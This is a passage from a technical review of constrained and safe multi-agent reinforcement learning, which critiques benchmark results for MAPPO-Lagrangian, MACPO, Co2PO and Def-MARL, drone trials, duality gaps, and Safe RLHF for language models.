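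MAPPO-Lagrangian also achieved higher reward than plain MAPPO on the ant tasks, although MAPPO had no constraint to satisfy. A constraint can never raise the best achievable reward, so MAPPO must have fallen short of its own optimum. An unconstrained baseline's return is therefore not an upper bound on what a safe team could achieve, and matching it is little evidence that a safe team is near its optimum.

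*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) simplifies MACPO. The method first computes the best new policy as if any policy were possible, then trains the network to imitate it. This ideal policy multiplies the old action probabilities by an exponential of the advantage, after subtracting costs weighted by a multiplier. The update has the same form as the natural policy gradient step that Ding and colleagues analysed for one agent. In practice, the method also adjusts the multiplier according to the measured constraint violation, so it is effectively a primal-dual algorithm.

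On the robots from Gu and colleagues, again with two to six agents and five seeds, all the safety-aware methods met the limits after 10 million samples. The new method had the best returns overall, again shown as curves. On a harder benchmark with robot hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian was slow to become safe, and in one task its cost dropped suddenly, along with much of its reward. It also needed different settings for different kinds of robot, whereas the other two safe methods used the same settings throughout the first benchmark.

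Zhao and colleagues set the cost limits at 25 for the long ant, 50 for the ant and 30 for the cheetah, half the cost that ordinary algorithms had reached after a million samples. The limits therefore depend on how badly an unsafe learner behaves early in training. For the ant, the printed limit is 250 times the one in the earlier paper, so "satisfies the constraint" means different things in the two studies.

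Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, report their final numbers, which makes comparison easier. In their method, agents communicate through a shared board. Each agent predicts whether a hazard is near and, if so, posts its position, its intention and whether it will give way. They tested five methods on seven tasks, with three seeds and a cost budget of 25 per episode. Each entry below gives the final return and then the final cost, leaving out plain MAPPO.

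| Task | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | Co2PO | HAPPO (ignores costs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2 agents | 1882 / 1.1 | 657 / 0.5 | 2018 / 15.2 | 2878 / 532 |
| Ant, 2 agents | 1038 / 1.4 | 378 / 0.5 | 1330 / 13.8 | 2041 / 428 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 1253 / 1.5 | 459 / 1.5 | 1308 / 11.3 | 1966 / 445 |
| Cheetah, 6 agents | 1754 / 2.2 | 1159 / 25.3 | 1829 / 8.9 | 3249 / 740 |
| Multi-goal 0 | 6.1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 | 8.1 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
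| Multi-goal 1 | 1.9 / 56 | −0.1 / 76 | 2.6 / 79 | 8.8 / 47 |
| Multi-goal 2 | 1.2 / 76 | −0.1 / 59 | 1.1 / 71 | 3.7 / 87 |

MACPO's theorem guarantees both safety and steady improvement, but the method has the lowest return on all seven tasks, and with six agents it ends slightly over the constraint limit.

On the four running tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian leaves more than 90 per cent of its budget unused. This rules out a certificate of optimality as long as the multiplier is positive. Here the multiplier started at 0.78 with a step size of $10^{-5}$, so a slack of 24 would need more than 3,000 updates to bring it down to zero. Even a lottery would beat the result. If the two cheetah agents drew together before each episode and used HAPPO's policies 4.5 per cent of the time, their expected cost would be exactly 25 and their expected return 1927 instead of 1882. (Nobody would want this in practice,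 because the unlucky episodes would cost 532.)

Co2PO was less safe than its final costs suggest. Between 29 and 45 per cent of its evaluation episodes on the running tasks exceeded the budget, against none for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Many of these episodes probably come from early training, since Co2PO became feasible only after 1.6 to 2.8 million of its 3 million steps. Patel and Truong accept early violations in exchange for faster learning, but concede that some real systems couldn't tolerate them.

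The board seems to help. Judged by the best feasible checkpoint, Co2PO scores 2054 on the two-agent cheetah and 1468 on the four-agent ant. Without the board it scores 1907 and 1365, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian. The board gives agents a shared signal, whose value the duality gap measures, but it also gives them information about the state that they couldn't see before. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so the difference of about 7 per cent can't be read as the value of the shared signal alone.

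In the first multi-goal task no method incurs any cost, so the constraint has no effect. In the other two, every method exceeds the budget in every evaluation episode. On multi-goal 1, HAPPO has both the highest return and the lowest cost. Its policy therefore achieves a higher Lagrangian than those of the constrained methods for any non-negative multiplier, so they can't have maximised their own Lagrangians. An ordinary failure to optimise is enough to explain this result, without a duality gap.

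### A target instead of a multiplier

Robots should usually have no collisions, which means a limit of zero. Zhang and colleagues explain why Lagrange multipliers make training unstable in that case. The total violation can't be negative, so the multiplier rises after every violation and never falls. As it grows, so does the gradient from any remaining violation. This instability is a practical consequence of the failure of Slater's condition.

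Their method, Def-MARL, replaces the multiplier by a target $z$ for the total task cost $J$ (the negative of a reward, so lower is better). Let $h(\pi)$ be the worst violation under policy $\pi$, at most zero if the policy is always safe. For each target, the algorithm looks for the policy that minimises

$$\max\{\,h(\pi),\; J(\pi)-z\,\}.$$

If the minimum is zero or less, some safe policy meets the target. The lowest such target is the best value a safe policy can achieve. This is known as the epigraph form in optimisation. Because the target $z$ is subtracted from the objective and doesn't multiply anything, a large $z$ can't make the gradient larger.

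Suppose a fast policy has $J=2$ and $h=1$, a medium one has $J=5$ and $h=-0.5$, and a slow one has $J=9$ and $h=-2$, where a positive $h$ violates the constraint. At a target of 3, the larger of $J$ minus the target and $h$ is 1 for the fast policy, 2 for the medium one and 6 for the slow one, so no policy meets both the target and the constraint. At a target of 5, this maximum is zero for the medium policy, which is therefore the solution.

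This reformulation does not require convexity, so it has no duality gap. For the game of Alatur and colleagues, with rewards in place of costs, the highest attainable target is 3.09, which is the true optimum for independent agents. The Lagrangian dual gives 3.5. The difficulty is now in the minimisation. If the target is 3.09 and both agents always choose action 1, they miss it by 0.09, and the shortfall grows if only one of them changes its policy. Agents that learn by small individual steps therefore stay there, and the search wrongly returns 3 as the highest attainable target.

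Def-MARL trains one policy for many cost targets by giving it the target $z$ as an input. During an episode, the target decreases at each step by the cost the team incurs. A central learner trains all the agents together, but at run time each agent finds the lowest target at which it predicts no constraint violation for itself. The agents should then exchange these values and adopt the highest. Zhang and colleagues prove that this matches the centralized solution, under an assumption that rules out ties between targets. They left out the exchange in their experiments, which made little difference on the six tasks where they compared the two versions.

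The Def-MARL experiments covered six navigation tasks with three agents and obstacles, and two cheetah tasks. They used three seeds and 32 starting positions. The baselines were fixed penalties of three sizes and MAPPO-Lagrangian with several multiplier settings. Small penalties and multipliers gave good task performance but frequent violations, while large ones gave safety but poor task performance. Def-MARL came closest to achieving both safety and good performance, using the same settings on every task.

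On the navigation tasks, between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent of the agents stayed safe for the whole episode. These rates are high but fall short of the zero violation in the problem statement. At 97.9 per cent, up to 6 per cent of runs with three agents may contain a violation. A policy trained with eight agents kept 99.5 per cent of 512 agents safe, so two or three agents still violated the constraints in a typical run. The method requires a safety margin because its learned safety predictions contain errors. In one task, the largest margin tested made every agent safe but raised the task cost by about a quarter compared with no margin.

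Zhang and colleagues write that Def-MARL reaches the global optimum. Their evidence is a corridor task in which its three agents end up covering all three goals, while agents trained with penalties leave one agent behind or ignore the goals altogether. The final positions are correct, but the objective adds up costs along the whole route, and nobody computed the lowest possible total, so a better safe route may exist.

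### Trials with drones

Zhang and colleagues also flew the policies on small Crazyflie drones. They compared the policies with model predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead using a known model of the drones.

In the corridor task, three drones had to pass through a narrow gap and cover three goals. Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting positions. A central planner with the same objective never succeeded, because it sent only the nearest drone and left the others behind. When the researchers assigned each drone a goal, the central planner succeeded in 87.5 per cent of runs. Separate planners for each drone, also with assigned goals, succeeded in 62.5 per cent. With seven drones in the same space, Def-MARL succeeded in all nine runs.

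In the other task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without coming too close. Def-MARL lost sight of the target for about 86 time steps on average, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for the separate planners. Def-MARL and the central planner stayed safe in all 16 runs, but the separate planners did so in only 7. The drones running Def-MARL waited on opposite sides of an obstacle and took turns watching the target.

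This is good evidence that learned teams can find coordinated behaviour that local planning misses, but much weaker evidence about rare accidents. After 16 runs without a failure, a true failure rate of up to 17 per cent is still compatible with the data at 95 per cent confidence. The central planner got stuck in a local minimum even with full information and a model of the drones. Zhang and colleagues add that their framework ignores noise, disturbances and communication delays, and that its theoretical safety no longer holds when training is imperfect.

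### Language models

For a language model, answering one prompt is a one-step decision process in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Developers usually train such models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Each judgement has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, for instance when someone asks how to make a weapon.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai and co-authors, 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness. People compare pairs of answers on each criterion independently and also mark whether each answer is safe. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness labels, and another learns a cost from the harmlessness labels, positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. The language model then maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit, using a multiplier that rises or falls with the measured cost.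 After three rounds of training on a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers to the paper's evaluation prompts fell from 53 to about 2.5 per cent.

That is a large improvement over the starting model, but a model can meet the limit and still give some harmful answers. The limit applies to the average cost over prompts, and costs can be negative, so very safe answers to harmless questions can offset a harmful one. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero.

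In one respect the theory fits language models better than it fits robots. Training normally includes a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ there is then exactly one best policy,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\Bigl(\frac{r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)}{\beta}\Bigr).$$

The penalty plays the same role as the entropy bonus in the last-iterate theorems for a single learner, so the best multiplier determines the policy as well as its value. A real network can only approximate this formula. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025) bounds the resulting loss in reward and constraint satisfaction in terms of how well the network can represent the ideal policy. This bound is closely related to the one Paternain and colleagues proved for networks in general.

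Both studies train a single model, so they provide no direct evidence about several models acting together. Models that sample their answers privately form an independent team, and the duality gap can return. A calculation with the game of Alatur and colleagues suggests that the penalty affects this gap too. The calculation penalises each agent by $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference that chooses both actions equally often. The gap is still about 0.4 at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.75$, the Lagrangian is concave for every multiplier up to 6, and the gap disappears. With a multiplier of about 0.65, both agents then choose action 2 with probability 0.71, which meets the constraint with equality. Strong regularisation can thus restore duality for a team, but it also keeps the models close to their reference, even if the reference behaves badly.

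A more basic objection to using constrained decision processes for this purpose is that the theory assumes someone has stated the constraint correctly and that it stays the same throughout. In a long conversation, or when one model passes a task to another, an instruction such as "do not contact the customer" may drop out of the text the model receives. The constraint is then no longer part of the problem, so no multiplier can enforce it.

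### Why duality gaps may not show up in benchmarks

In these experiments, Lagrangian methods for teams of agents often satisfy the constraints and achieve good returns, even though strong duality can fail for teams. None of the robot studies tested why the methods work despite this, so the explanations below are hypotheses, some better supported than others.

The benchmarks may be unable to reveal a gap. In the game of Alatur and colleagues, a team with a fixed multiplier above 1 can settle on "always action 1", which has zero cost and earns 3, less than 3 per cent below the optimum of 3.09. In a results table, this would look like a complete success. The low costs of MAPPO-Lagrangian in Patel and Truong's experiments could reflect the same behaviour, but a badly tuned multiplier would explain them equally well.

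Loose limits are another possible explanation. If the best unconstrained policy already meets the limit, the best multiplier is zero and there is no gap. Zhao and colleagues found that MAPPO-Lagrangian performed much like plain MAPPO except on the cheetah, where the limit was far below the cost of the unconstrained methods. This supports the explanation for some of their tasks. But loose limits can't explain the results on Patel and Truong's running tasks, where the policies that ignore costs have costs at least eleven times the budget.

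The optima may also be nearly deterministic. A team has a duality gap only if every optimal joint policy needs correlated random choices, and Patel and Truong evaluate all their policies without randomness. Single-agent theory supports this possibility. If all agents see the full state, Rozada and colleagues' result on deterministic policies in continuous models applies to the team as a whole, so such a team has no duality gap under their conditions. The agents can in effect use small random variations in the state as a shared source of randomness. The benchmarks may not meet these conditions, since a simulator without noise violates them and the agents often see only part of the state.

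Central training probably helps in a different way. During training, the networks that estimate rewards and costs can use information from all the agents, which gives each agent a better estimate of how its changes affect the team. This may lead to a better local optimum. Central training can't remove a duality gap, because the agents still randomise independently after training. All the methods that Patel and Truong compare use central training, so their results don't show what it contributes.

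Small games would allow a direct test of whether the standard methods find the optimum, because one can compute the best reward for joint policies by linear programming and the best reward for product policies by search. In the game of Alatur and colleagues, for example, a researcher could train the methods with and without a shared coin and compare the results with both optima.
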